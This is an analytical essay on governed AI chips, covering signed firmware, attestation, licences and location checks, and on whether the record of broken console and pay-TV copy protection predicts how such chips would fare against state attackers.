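# State attackers, chip factories and the record of broken copy protection: how far it predicts the fate of governed AI chips

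## Governed AI chips, copy protection and the attackers each must withstand

A governed AI chip is a processor for training or running artificial intelligence that has a mechanism to report on its use, limit that use, or make it depend on a licence. Researchers call security features of this kind hardware-enabled mechanisms. They can be in the chip or around it, and they verify or enforce rules about how people use it.

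The idea of governed AI chips owes much to American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken chips there anyway. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, into China over three months. Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a detailed case for moving the rules into the hardware. It argues that export controls must be very broad to work, which hurts American firms, and that officials struggle to enforce them even then. A rule inside the chip could be narrower, and a software update could change it.

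Sceptics point to the record of copy protection. For decades, makers of games consoles, film discs and pay-television boxes built locks into devices they sold to the people most eager to break them, and many of the locks failed. But the people who broke them were mostly hobbyists and commercial pirates. A state that wanted to remove the controls on a governed chip might have laboratories, recruits inside the chip companies and its own chip factories, so the copy-protection record may understate what a state could do.

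### How the mechanisms work

Most of the proposals build on signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The vendor uses a secret signing key to compute a digital signature for each firmware release. At start-up, the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored on the chip and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Anyone may read the public key, but knowing it does not let them produce a signature. The other mechanisms depend on signed firmware, because anyone who can load their own firmware can leave out the rules the official version enforces. CNAS sketches a design in which every high-performance data-centre chip contains a hardened security module that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware is both valid and up to date. Requiring up-to-date firmware lets the vendor repair a flaw after sale,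 since owners cannot stay on the faulty version.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. Typically, a remote verifier sends the chip a new random number, and the chip returns that number with a fingerprint of its firmware, both signed with a secret key stored in the chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. According to CNAS, Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Attestation can also be combined with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Together they could let a company prove how much computation a training run used without handing over its data.

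Attestation only reports on a chip, whereas an operating licence can stop it from working. The chip runs only while it holds a current licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew periodically. CNAS compares this to the product licences that unlock commercial software. The regulator would withhold renewal from an owner who, for example, had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused to take part in a legally required check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which cryptography lets a chip perform operations only under licence. Someone who steals a chip with a remote off-switch can keep using it by disconnecting it from the network, but a stolen chip with an expiring licence stops working when the licence runs out.

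Location checks use the speed of light. As Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained the method to Transformer, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with its authenticated identity. The server times the exchange. If the round trip takes a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and in practice closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of that speed and cables do not run straight. The holder can add delay but cannot take any away, so he can make a chip look farther off than it is and never nearer. Several landmarks together narrow the area. What the test really locates, though, is whatever device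 holds the chip's secret key. If someone gets the key out of the chip, the answer no longer says where the chip is.

### Why copy protection is the usual comparison

Digital rights management, or DRM, means technical locks that stop a device's owner from copying content or running unauthorised software. Ordinary encryption protects two willing parties from an outsider, but with DRM the recipient is also the potential attacker. A film disc is encrypted, for example, but the player must contain the key to show the film. The customer therefore has both the encrypted film and the key, and can spend as long as he likes trying to break the protection.

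A governed chip is in the same position. Its owner has paid for it, keeps it in his own building, and may have a strong interest in making it do what the vendor or a government forbids. CNAS makes a similar comparison, but to support an optimistic point. It cites the hardware that keeps unauthorised apps off iPhones and the security modules that multiplayer games use against cheats as signs that much of the necessary technology already ships. That is fair, but iPhone owners have a long history of getting around that hardware.

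How much a break matters depends on whether it works on other chips. A class break is one discovery or theft that defeats every chip of a type with almost no further effort. A leaked signing key would be one, because anyone holding it could approve firmware that every chip of that model accepts. An attacker must repeat a per-chip attack on each chip. Cutting and rewiring a finished chip's circuits with a focused ion beam is a per-chip attack, unless the attacker learns something from one chip that defeats all the others.

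Designers can deal with an attacker who has tools and time in two broad ways. A tamper-resistant device fails or shuts itself off when someone physically tampers with it. A tamper-evident device keeps working, but the tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. CNAS considers tamper-evidence the more feasible next step and thinks it could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Its longer-term aim is full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections.

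### Who the attacker is

"A state" is too vague an attacker to design against. The most widely useful scale comes from RAND, an American research organisation, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* divided attackers into five "operational capacity" levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints and reuses the definitions. Each level covers single operations roughly as capable as, or less capable than, the one described below.

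| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer means but significant access |
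| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. The people who broke consumer copy protection mostly fall between OC1 and OC3, with hobbyists at the bottom and better-funded pirates at the top. The budget at the top of OC5 is a thousand times the budget at the top of OC3.

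Stronger attackers differ from weaker ones in more than money. Of the 38 ways to steal a model that RAND examined, eight were probably infeasible for anyone up to OC3 and probably feasible at OC4 or OC5. If something similar holds for chips, some kinds of attack would be missing altogether from a record made by hobbyists and pirates. It may not hold, because RAND built the scale to classify cyber operations against AI companies, and a level on it does not translate into a number of chips that a laboratory could open in a month. RAND's experts also agreed much less about what attackers can do at OC4 and OC5, the levels at issue here, than at the lower three.

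RAND's levels rank attackers by their means, not by whether they mind getting caught. CNAS separately distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the holder has little reason to interfere with the chip. In a covertly adversarial setting, the holder may well tamper with it but cares about being caught, as a cloud company would if it hoped to buy next year's chips from the same vendor. In an openly adversarial setting, the holder does not care who finds out. Tamper-evidence is a good defence against the cloud company but close to worthless against a military laboratory with smuggled chips, which has no inspectors to fear and no relationship with the vendor to lose. The same government could fall into the covert or the open setting, depending on whether it has signed an agreement that it wants others to believe it is keeping.

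It also helps to take apart three things that a state may have, because they threaten different parts of the system.

A laboratory can try to read out a secret or disable a circuit on chips that the state already holds. The state's gain depends on whether the result works on one chip or on all of them.

An insider at the vendor, the regulator or a supplier may be able to copy or misuse a signing key without using an ion beam on the chip. RAND puts insiders acting on their own at OC3, the same class as criminal syndicates, so this threat exists even when no state is involved. States can also seek out insiders, and RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and placing candidates in jobs.

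A state with leading-edge fabrication, meaning manufacture at the smallest transistor sizes in volume production, can make ungoverned chips instead of attacking governed ones. RAND's scale does not cover this capability, because a chip industry is not an operation and would cost more than a billion dollars to build. Few states are candidates, and even a state with excellent laboratories and patient recruiters may lack the factories. CNAS notes that a small number of allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, and therefore thinks they could agree to put mechanisms into every cutting-edge chip.

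### What exists at the end of 2026

The legislation furthest along is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would have to study additional safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

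Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the bill's inclusion in the annual defence bill. His was the last signature its supporters needed, according to sources who spoke anonymously about private negotiations. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. The same package contains two related measures. One of them, the Match Act, would tighten controls on the chipmaking machines that Dutch and Japanese firms sell to China, so Congress is dealing with the chips and the factories at once. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65% (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation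 to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

According to Eastland, the Act would require a mechanism to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that site inspections and sworn company declarations would count, as well as signals from the chip. If so, an exporter could comply without adding anything to the chip. Signals would be the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found in September that they would also be the cheapest. With any of these options, the Act would only reveal where chips are, not switch off any that had been diverted.

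On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would, on its own initiative, require some overseas cloud firms that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies, for Commerce Department audits, which chips a customer has and where they are, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

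Fleet Intelligence is software that runs on the customer's server and sends operating data from the processors to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it supports three generations of Nvidia chips and adds cryptographic attestation on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia has not said when it will enforce the requirement or how the audits will verify location. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* notes that the tool is neither a GPS unit in the chip nor a remote off-switch. It is suited to monitoring a covertly adversarial customer with a business to protect. A smuggler would not install it, and Nvidia could then learn at most that some chips were not reporting.

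Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. This is roughly the expiring-licence idea. According to Infobae, Foster also told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but not in writing, that they could meet the Act's tracking requirements. The industry's trade association had called those requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. Even if it is accurate, the ability to track a cooperative customer's chips is little evidence that the chips could withstand a hostile state.

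No AI chip in service is known to have a mechanism built to resist a state. CNAS wrote in 2024 that vendors do not typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that trusted execution environments are not secure against physical attack, and that their users have to trust whoever has physical access not to try. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, among its open challenges. More ambitious designs, such as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which would scatter thousands of separate licence checks across a future chip, remain proposals. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate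 hardware security in 18 months to four years of serious work. Until someone does, most of the evidence on whether a governed chip can withstand a state has to come from attacks on other kinds of hardware.

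## The view that the record understates the threat from states

Chris Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, set out this view in an essay about the CNAS report and a similar one from RAND. He considers governed chips very close to DRM in their design and in how they enforce rules, but he thinks the attacker will be different.

CNAS had cited the iPhone as an encouraging precedent. Rohlf agrees that the Secure Enclave, the processor that guards an iPhone's keys, has largely withstood attack in recent years, but he thinks the stakes are too different for the comparison to help. Jailbreaking a phone, which removes Apple's limits on what it can run, does little harm, while a government that gets around the mechanism in a governed chip has defeated an export control. A government will therefore invest far more than anyone has put into a jailbreak, and Rohlf thinks designers should assume that it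 will find and exploit any flaw.

A state could spend the money on several kinds of attack. If the mechanism is mostly software, a state can probably extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, and scrambling the code to make it hard to read is not guaranteed to prevent this. Rohlf also expects states to go after the source code where developers keep it, the devices of the engineers who wrote it, and the software supply chain. Criminals stole internal files from Nvidia in 2022, so such theft does not require a state. Building the rules into hardware makes them harder to defeat, but it costs more per chip and can leave less space for computing cores. Attackers can still target the hardware physically, by disturbing the chip while it runs or measuring signals that leak from it. Rohlf thinks such attacks are "usually not insurmountable" for a state that can get hold of the devices in large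 quantities.

Since he expects a determined state to find a way into some chips, Rohlf wants the cost of the attack to rise with every chip. Suppose an attacker wants to free *n* chips from their controls. The total cost is roughly

$$C(n) = F + c\,n$$

where *F* is the one-off cost of finding a way in and *c* is the cost of applying it to each chip. A class break is the case where *c* is close to zero. Rohlf's example is a programming error, common to every chip, that lets an attacker run his own code. At the other extreme, each chip could derive its own key from tiny irregularities in its manufacture (engineers call the circuit a physically unclonable function), and the attacker would need custom hardware to extract every key separately. Then *c* could be large.

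Rohlf gives no figures, but RAND's budgets allow an estimate of the effect. An attacker who spends $1 million on a class break, the limit of RAND's third level, and uses it on 100,000 chips pays $10 per chip. Even at $1 billion, the limit of the highest level, the cost is only $10,000 per chip, and it falls further as the state acquires more chips. A bigger budget cannot reduce *c* in this way.

Vendors normally fix flaws with an update, but Rohlf doubts this will be straightforward when an adversary has the chips. The CNAS design stops a chip from running on out-of-date firmware, but an attacker who already controls the chip may be able to remove that check too. So Rohlf concludes that the mechanism must be near perfect to have long-term value. He adds that it protects nothing if a buyer can get equally good ungoverned chips, and that China is investing heavily in making its own chips.

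The argument depends mostly on the claim about investment, which Rohlf asserts more than he shows. The history of pay television gives it some support. Markus Kuhn, a Cambridge computer scientist who broke several pay-TV systems, concluded in his slides *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip "within weeks" if they see a chance of a million dollars in profit. The chips that the Financial Times traced into China over three months were worth a thousand times as much. The value of a shipment is not the profit from unlocking it, but that profit could be a small fraction of the value and still exceed a million dollars.

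### Who broke the locks

Rohlf's argument is strongest if the people who broke DRM were weak attackers. Some of them clearly were. Others had laboratories and money.

Many of the console details below come from *Breaking the console*, a history by the embedded-systems engineer Sergio Prado. Most of the older times come from *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), the talk in which the group fail0verflow announced that it had broken the PlayStation 3. The times run from a product's release to the first public break, unless the table gives a date instead.

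| Target | Attacker | Known resources | Time to break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox (2001) | Andrew Huang, an MIT graduate student | A $33 circuit board and a programmable chip | 4 months | Exposed a secret shared by every console |
| Xbox 360 (2005) | Various hackers; later two known as GliGli and Tiros | Cheap hardware for the later attack | 12 months; 2011 for the later attack | Software could not fix the later attack; Microsoft changed the hardware |
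| PlayStation 3 (2006) | fail0verflow, then George Hotz | A small team and one independent researcher | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony began to shut out Linux | Sony's private signing key became public |
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | ReSwitched and other independent teams | A piece of wire and a USB connection, once they had found the flaw | About a year | Permanent flaw in every console with the original chip |
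| Xbox One (2013) | Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher | Inspection tools he built himself | More than 12 years | Unpatchable, but needs hardware work on each console |
| Canal Plus TV cards | Disputed; Canal Plus accused NDS, a competitor | Allegedly a corporate laboratory | Code online by March 1999 | Counterfeit cards flooded Italy |
| EchoStar TV cards | NDS engineers found a weakness; who published the code is disputed | A corporate laboratory, in NDS's case | Code online in December 2000 | EchoStar replaced more than 9 million cards |
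| DISH "Nagra 3" TV cards (2007) | Commercial pirates | A specialised microscope, $20,000 in cash, a $250,000 reward | Prosecutors reported no break | Three convictions |

The attack on the first Xbox was about the most amateur in the record. The console's start-up secret was inside a custom chip, which sent it to the processor unencrypted over connections that Microsoft apparently considered too fast to tap. Huang (2002) tapped them anyway and described how in an MIT memo, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*. The commercial instrument for the job cost more than $25,000. Huang made his own from a $33 board and a chip left over from his thesis work, and a more suitable chip would have cost about $50. He noted that cheap prototyping services had put such attacks within reach of "even poor students".

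Huang considered opening the custom chip but decided against it. The work would have required specialised facilities and an electron microscope, and although companies sold this service, he judged it difficult, expensive and slow. A state could easily have afforded it. If Microsoft had protected the connections properly, Huang might have failed, and the Xbox might have been recorded as a success even though nobody had attacked it with an electron microscope.

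Sony lost more than Microsoft did, and the attack on it didn't require a microscope. Sony's signing software used the same number every time, although the method requires a fresh random one. Outsiders could therefore calculate the private key from any two signatures, without a spy inside the company to steal it. Hotz then published the key, which Sony could not easily revoke because the root of the consoles' security depended on it.

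How long a lock lasts is a poor measure of its strength, because it also depends on how much people want to break it. The hacking group fail0verflow made this point about its own work. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years, while none of the eleven other devices for which the group gave a time lasted more than a year, and the Wii lasted a month. But Sony had originally let owners run Linux on the PlayStation 3, which gave some hackers a reason to leave it alone until Sony removed the feature. *Playstation 3 Hacking* suggests that the console might never have been broken if Sony had kept Linux. An editorial at GamesIndustry.biz called this view too idealistic, because plenty of people had been attacking the console long before Sony removed Linux, and devices for getting around console protection were a big business as well as a hobby. A company developed the first plug-in device that unlocked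 the PlayStation 3, and hobbyists then copied it.

Rohlf's point gains some support if fail0verflow was right about motive, since attackers with a new reason to try got in much faster. If the editorial was right, the four years are better evidence that the console was strong, though only against hobbyists and small businesses.

Hobbyists who attacked the Nintendo Switch also got part of their head start from work that governments had, in effect, paid for. Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues (2019) began work when the console came out in March 2017, and they report in *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* that other teams kept finding the same kinds of flaws independently. One team soon released a toolkit that reused an exploit known as Pegasus, after spyware that its maker sells to governments for breaking into phones.

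The Xbox One is the most encouraging console for anyone designing a governed chip because it lasted the longest. It came out in 2013, and nobody publicly broke the code built into its main chip until Gaasedelen presented his attack in 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes an account that says Gaasedelen had to develop new tools because he could not see what was happening inside the console. The attack disturbs the chip's power supply at two precise moments. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says that the attack cannot be mass-replicated because it needs delicate work on the hardware, which would also make it the least damaging of the console breaks.

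"Twelve years unbroken" slightly overstates the console's record. Prado points out that in 2024 someone published a way to take over one of the console's operating systems, though this left the chip's protection intact. Gaasedelen showed his attack only on the original model.

### The pay-television laboratory

None of the console hackers is known to have had anything like a state's laboratory. The closest case to that is the fight between pay-TV companies around 2000. Their subscribers received a smart card whose chip unscrambled the channels they had paid for, and anyone who could read out the chip's code and keys could sell counterfeit cards.

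Rupert Murdoch's News Corp owned 78.8% of NDS, which made such cards. According to *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (Chenoweth, 2002), NDS had opened a research facility in Haifa, Israel, by early 1997. Oliver Kommerling, a hacker, said he had helped set it up and had recruited and trained all its engineers. He and Kuhn later wrote what became a standard text on reverse engineering smart cards, covering acids, microscopic probes, lasers and ion beams. NDS also put other hackers on its payroll, and its security staff came to include a former deputy head of Israel's internal security service, a former American counter-intelligence officer and a former Scotland Yard commander.

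A state attacker might resemble a larger NDS. NDS had a laboratory, specialists and people who knew how intelligence services work. It would probably rank near the top of the third level or the bottom of the fourth on RAND's scale, although RAND didn't design the scale for laboratories.

In March 2002 the French company Canal Plus sued NDS, claiming losses of $1 billion. Canal Plus alleged that NDS had extracted the code in Haifa from Canal Plus cards and arranged for it to be published on a hackers' website. The code appeared there in March 1999, and late that year counterfeit cards flooded Italy. Leonard (2003), in *Satellite Espionage?*, reports that pre-tax losses at Telepiu, Canal Plus's Italian service, grew from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000. Canal Plus's main witness was Kommerling, who by then had fallen out with NDS. He said in a sworn statement that he had taught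 NDS how to extract the code and that NDS employees had told him how it reached the website.

NDS denied all of it. Its chief executive blamed "the inferior nature" of Canal Plus's technology, according to TV Technology's *Canal+ Sues NDS for Alleged Anti-Competitive Acts; NDS Plans to Countersue*. He said pirates had targeted Canal Plus on their own in 1998 and that Canal Plus had no plan for replacing its cards periodically. NDS also said Canal Plus had acknowledged reverse engineering its competitors' cards. The claims never went to trial. Canal Plus's parent company, which was deep in debt, sold Telepiu to News Corp and agreed to withdraw the suit as part of the deal.

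EchoStar, the American company behind DISH Network, sued NDS in 2003 over code for EchoStar's cards that had appeared online in December 2000, and demanded about $2 billion. After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury found only that NDS had illegally received EchoStar's signal once, in a test of a piracy method, and the damages came to less than $2,000. In *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial court that the jury had rejected the claim that NDS was responsible for the leak. It called NDS the winning party and awarded it $17.9 million in legal fees. The Supreme Court declined to hear EchoStar's appeal in 2012.

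So this case does not prove that a corporate laboratory sabotaged a competitor. But the trial also produced evidence of what the laboratory could do, which NDS did not dispute. Its engineers testified that they had reverse engineered satellite-TV cards in Haifa, and Next TV's *Judge Temporarily Halts Echostar-NDS Group Trial, Admonishes CEO* reports that they confirmed finding the weakness in EchoStar's. They denied leaking it. If they were telling the truth, a funded laboratory found a hole in a security system used in millions of homes and kept quiet about it, as one would expect an intelligence agency to do, and the public learned of it because two companies went to court.

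The trial did not show that the laboratory could do something the pirates could not. NDS argued that information on hacking EchoStar had been online since 1996, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. Opinions also varied a lot on what such work required. When Canal Plus sued, a British security consultant said in an article carried by Dawn that hacking a smart card was no longer "a garage activity" and took sophisticated laboratory equipment and a lot of money. Six years later Zetter (2008), in *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, visited Christopher Tarnovsky, a former NDS employee, in the laboratory where he had set up as a consultant and was researching chips with microscopes and computers worth thousands of dollars. That is less than one might expect, though the equipment may matter less than the years he had spent learning to use it.

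Pirates could raise money too. When DISH announced its new Nagra 3 cards in 2007, a California businessman named Jung Kwak faced losing the market for his satellite receivers, which people used to watch DISH without paying. He admitted reimbursing an associate for a specialised microscope, paying $20,000 in cash for photographs of what was supposedly a dissected card, and offering $250,000 for the contents of its memory (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, 2010). This puts him at RAND's third level, well above a student with a $33 board. The FBI investigated and he went to prison, a risk that a state's laboratory would not face.

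### What follows about states

The premise that amateurs carried out the attacks in the record is therefore about half true. It holds for most of the consoles, but in pay television, companies and organised pirates paid for serious laboratory work. Even so, the best-funded attackers in the table worked far below the top of RAND's scale, and the inference from the record to states depends more on that gap than on whether the attackers were strictly amateurs.

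A state can spend much more effort than earlier attackers did, so any lock they broke would also fall to a state. If an attacker failed, the lock probably takes more effort to break than he spent, assuming he spent it sensibly, but that does not tell us whether it takes more than a state would spend. A lock that Huang broke with a $33 board and a spare chip would not stop a state. A lock that would have cost him $100,000 to break would have looked excellent in 2002, but it probably would not stop a state either.

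The record puts only an upper bound on security. Each break shows that a lock was no stronger than some level, but a lock that survived may still have been too weak to stop a state.

The first half of this assumes that a state can do anything a hobbyist can. Thousands of people with different habits of thought may find something that a disciplined team would miss, but I don't think this matters much, because hobbyists usually publish what they find and a state can read it. A state can also hire them, as NDS did.

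The Xbox One is probably a harder target for a state than the first Xbox was, but its twelve-year survival is still weak evidence of strength. TechSpot calls Gaasedelen's attack the first *public*, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, which leaves open an earlier secret one. Hobbyists announce their breaks for the credit and pirates have to sell theirs, but a government that had broken the Xbox One, if it ever had a reason to, would have told nobody.

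The other problem is that console makers also protect their products by making a break less rewarding. Prado gives the example of the PlayStation 4, whose owners lose access to Sony's online network if they jailbreak it. That is enough to deter people who like to play online. Some of the apparent strength of recent consoles may come from penalties of this kind, which would not deter a military laboratory in an openly adversarial state.

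Governed chips might also get less public testing than consoles did. Anyone could buy an Xbox, and thousands of curious people did, but few hobbyists will own a data-centre processor they can afford to ruin. Some flaws that hobbyists would have found and published in a console could therefore stay in a governed chip until a state finds them, and the vendor would get no warning.

### Whether the locks were just cheap

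The failures of existing locks count against a governed chip only if its designers would do about as badly. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, argues that they need not. The essay is about trusted execution environments, but its argument applies more widely. It attributes many of the breaks to a lack of demand for high security. Intel and AMD sell to customers who will not give up more than a few percent of performance, or money, for better protection. Intel's version once defended against attackers who feed old memory contents back to the processor, but Intel removed that defence because it reduced performance. Meanwhile, the most rigorous work on hardware security went into small, cheap devices such as bank cards and SIM cards. The essay's author is working on more secure hardware of this kind and so has a stake in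 the answer, but the account of what buyers would pay for is plausible.

The older cases support it to some extent. The first Xbox had only 512 bytes for its secret start-up code, which Huang thought was probably too little for a proper signature check. He recommended one anyway, though it would require some extra silicon. NDS had lost control of its British cards by 1994, and a former employee told Chenoweth that the early ones left out part of the encryption method to save money. Microsoft later took much more care over the Xbox One. Pure Xbox (2026) describes a 2019 talk in which Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, explained how his team had improved on earlier consoles. The first Xbox's protection lasted four months and the Xbox One's lasted more than twelve years, so better engineering evidently helped.

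More money would not have prevented every failure, though. Sony chose a sound signature method but used it incorrectly. Nintendo made a programming error in code that nobody could change after manufacture. A larger budget pays for more checking, but the state attacker Rohlf describes needs only one error that the designers missed. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, doubts that a hack-proof computer is possible, especially when the attacker has physical possession of it.

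Better design can also be better against the wrong attacker. Kuhn proposed a scheme for pay-TV cards that avoids a single shared secret. The broadcaster makes 300 keys, in ten rows of 30, and gives each card one key from every row. If pirates open 20 cards, they learn some of the keys, and the broadcaster stops using those. It has to replace only the cards whose ten keys have all become known. For *m* opened cards, that fraction is

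$$\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{30}\right)^{m}\right)^{10}$$

With *m* = 20 this comes to 0.08%, as Kuhn says. In a system of nine million cards, the broadcaster would replace about 7,500, whereas EchoStar had to replace all of its cards at a cost of more than $90 million. With *m* = 200, however, the same formula gives about 99%, so a scheme that works very well against pirates who can open 20 cards is nearly useless against a laboratory that can open 200. A designer could use more keys, but would need a good idea of how many devices the attacker can open, and the history of piracy is a poor guide to how many a state could open.

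The Flashbots essay's examples of bank and SIM cards are only partly reassuring, for a similar reason. Pay-TV cards belonged to the same family of small security chips, and NDS's laboratory could open them. An AI chip is also far larger and more complicated. According to the essay, recent research makes the protections easier to apply to complex circuits. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown that a chip protected this way would stop a state.

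Buyers of governed chips also gain much less from the protection than buyers of other secure hardware, because it is meant to restrict them. A bank wants its cards to be secure, and a cloud customer may want a trusted execution environment to protect its own data. If buyers would not give up a few percent of performance for their own security, they are unlikely to do so for an export control, so a government would probably have to require the better protection by law.

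## The view that state attacks do not scale and can be detected

Rohlf worries about attacks that get cheaper per chip as a state acquires more chips, but laboratory attacks may not follow that pattern. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, accepts that a state can open, probe and rewire a chip, but doubts that it could do this to enough chips to matter. He surveyed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware and sorted potential attackers into three tiers.

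| Tier | Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the defence must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Mostly logical: altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| 2 | Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips, with equipment on open sale | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
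| 3 | States with semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories | Rewiring circuits, probing, full reverse engineering | Make sure that others can later find evidence of the attack |

Chipmakers use failure-analysis laboratories to find out why chips fail, and an attacker can use the same instruments to study a working chip. Ansari thinks a state with such a laboratory could defeat the protections on a single chip. But he writes that "individually editing or probing thousands of chips is economically implausible", even for a highly capable attacker.

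He gives no cost per chip to support this, and he doesn't assign budgets to his tiers. The third tier would presumably include both of RAND's top two levels, which have budgets of $10 million and $1 billion, so an attack that is implausible at the lower budget may be plausible at the higher one.

If the claim is right, a governed chip does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA cannot physically prevent diversion, so it looks for signs of it by comparing the material a country has declared with what inspectors find, and by using cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. For chips, Ansari suggests inspections, cutting some chips open, and checking a registry for inconsistencies. A state that attacked its own chips would then risk being caught.

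Ansari also explains why the comparison is imperfect. Border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but no such detector exists for AI chips, and the IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects.

Whether a state has consented matters a lot, because the two claims in this view, that attacks do not scale and that they can be detected, help against different kinds of state. Evidence of tampering may deter a covertly adversarial state even if the attack is cheap, but only the cost of the attack can stop an openly adversarial one. Ansari's standard suits the first kind of state, but export controls exist mainly because of the second.

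### Thousands of locks on one chip

The claim that state attacks do not scale would be easier to believe if chips were designed to slow down an attacker's laboratory work. James Petrie proposes doing this in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* by putting thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, throughout each chip.

Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address. The block also keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers up and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip's results become faulty.

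To get more allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number only, which prevents reuse, as in attestation. The block then checks the signature using a public key built into its wiring.

All this takes surprisingly little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or slightly under 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when CNAS wrote its report, has 80 billion. So 10,000 blocks would use

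$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

of the transistors, and Petrie estimates that they would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

Petrie says in one place that an attacker would have to get around every block, and in another that he would have to disable most of them. Either way he must do it without damaging the logic beside them, which Petrie would place as close as possible to the security circuits. Suppose that the attacker needs to alter all *n* blocks and that each alteration succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that he ends up with a working chip is

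$$p^{\,n}$$

If an attack on each block independently has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of freeing all 10,000 blocks is about 1 in 22,000. It therefore matters whether the attacker must free every block or only most of them. He might settle for a slower chip if he can separate the blocks he has freed from the rest.

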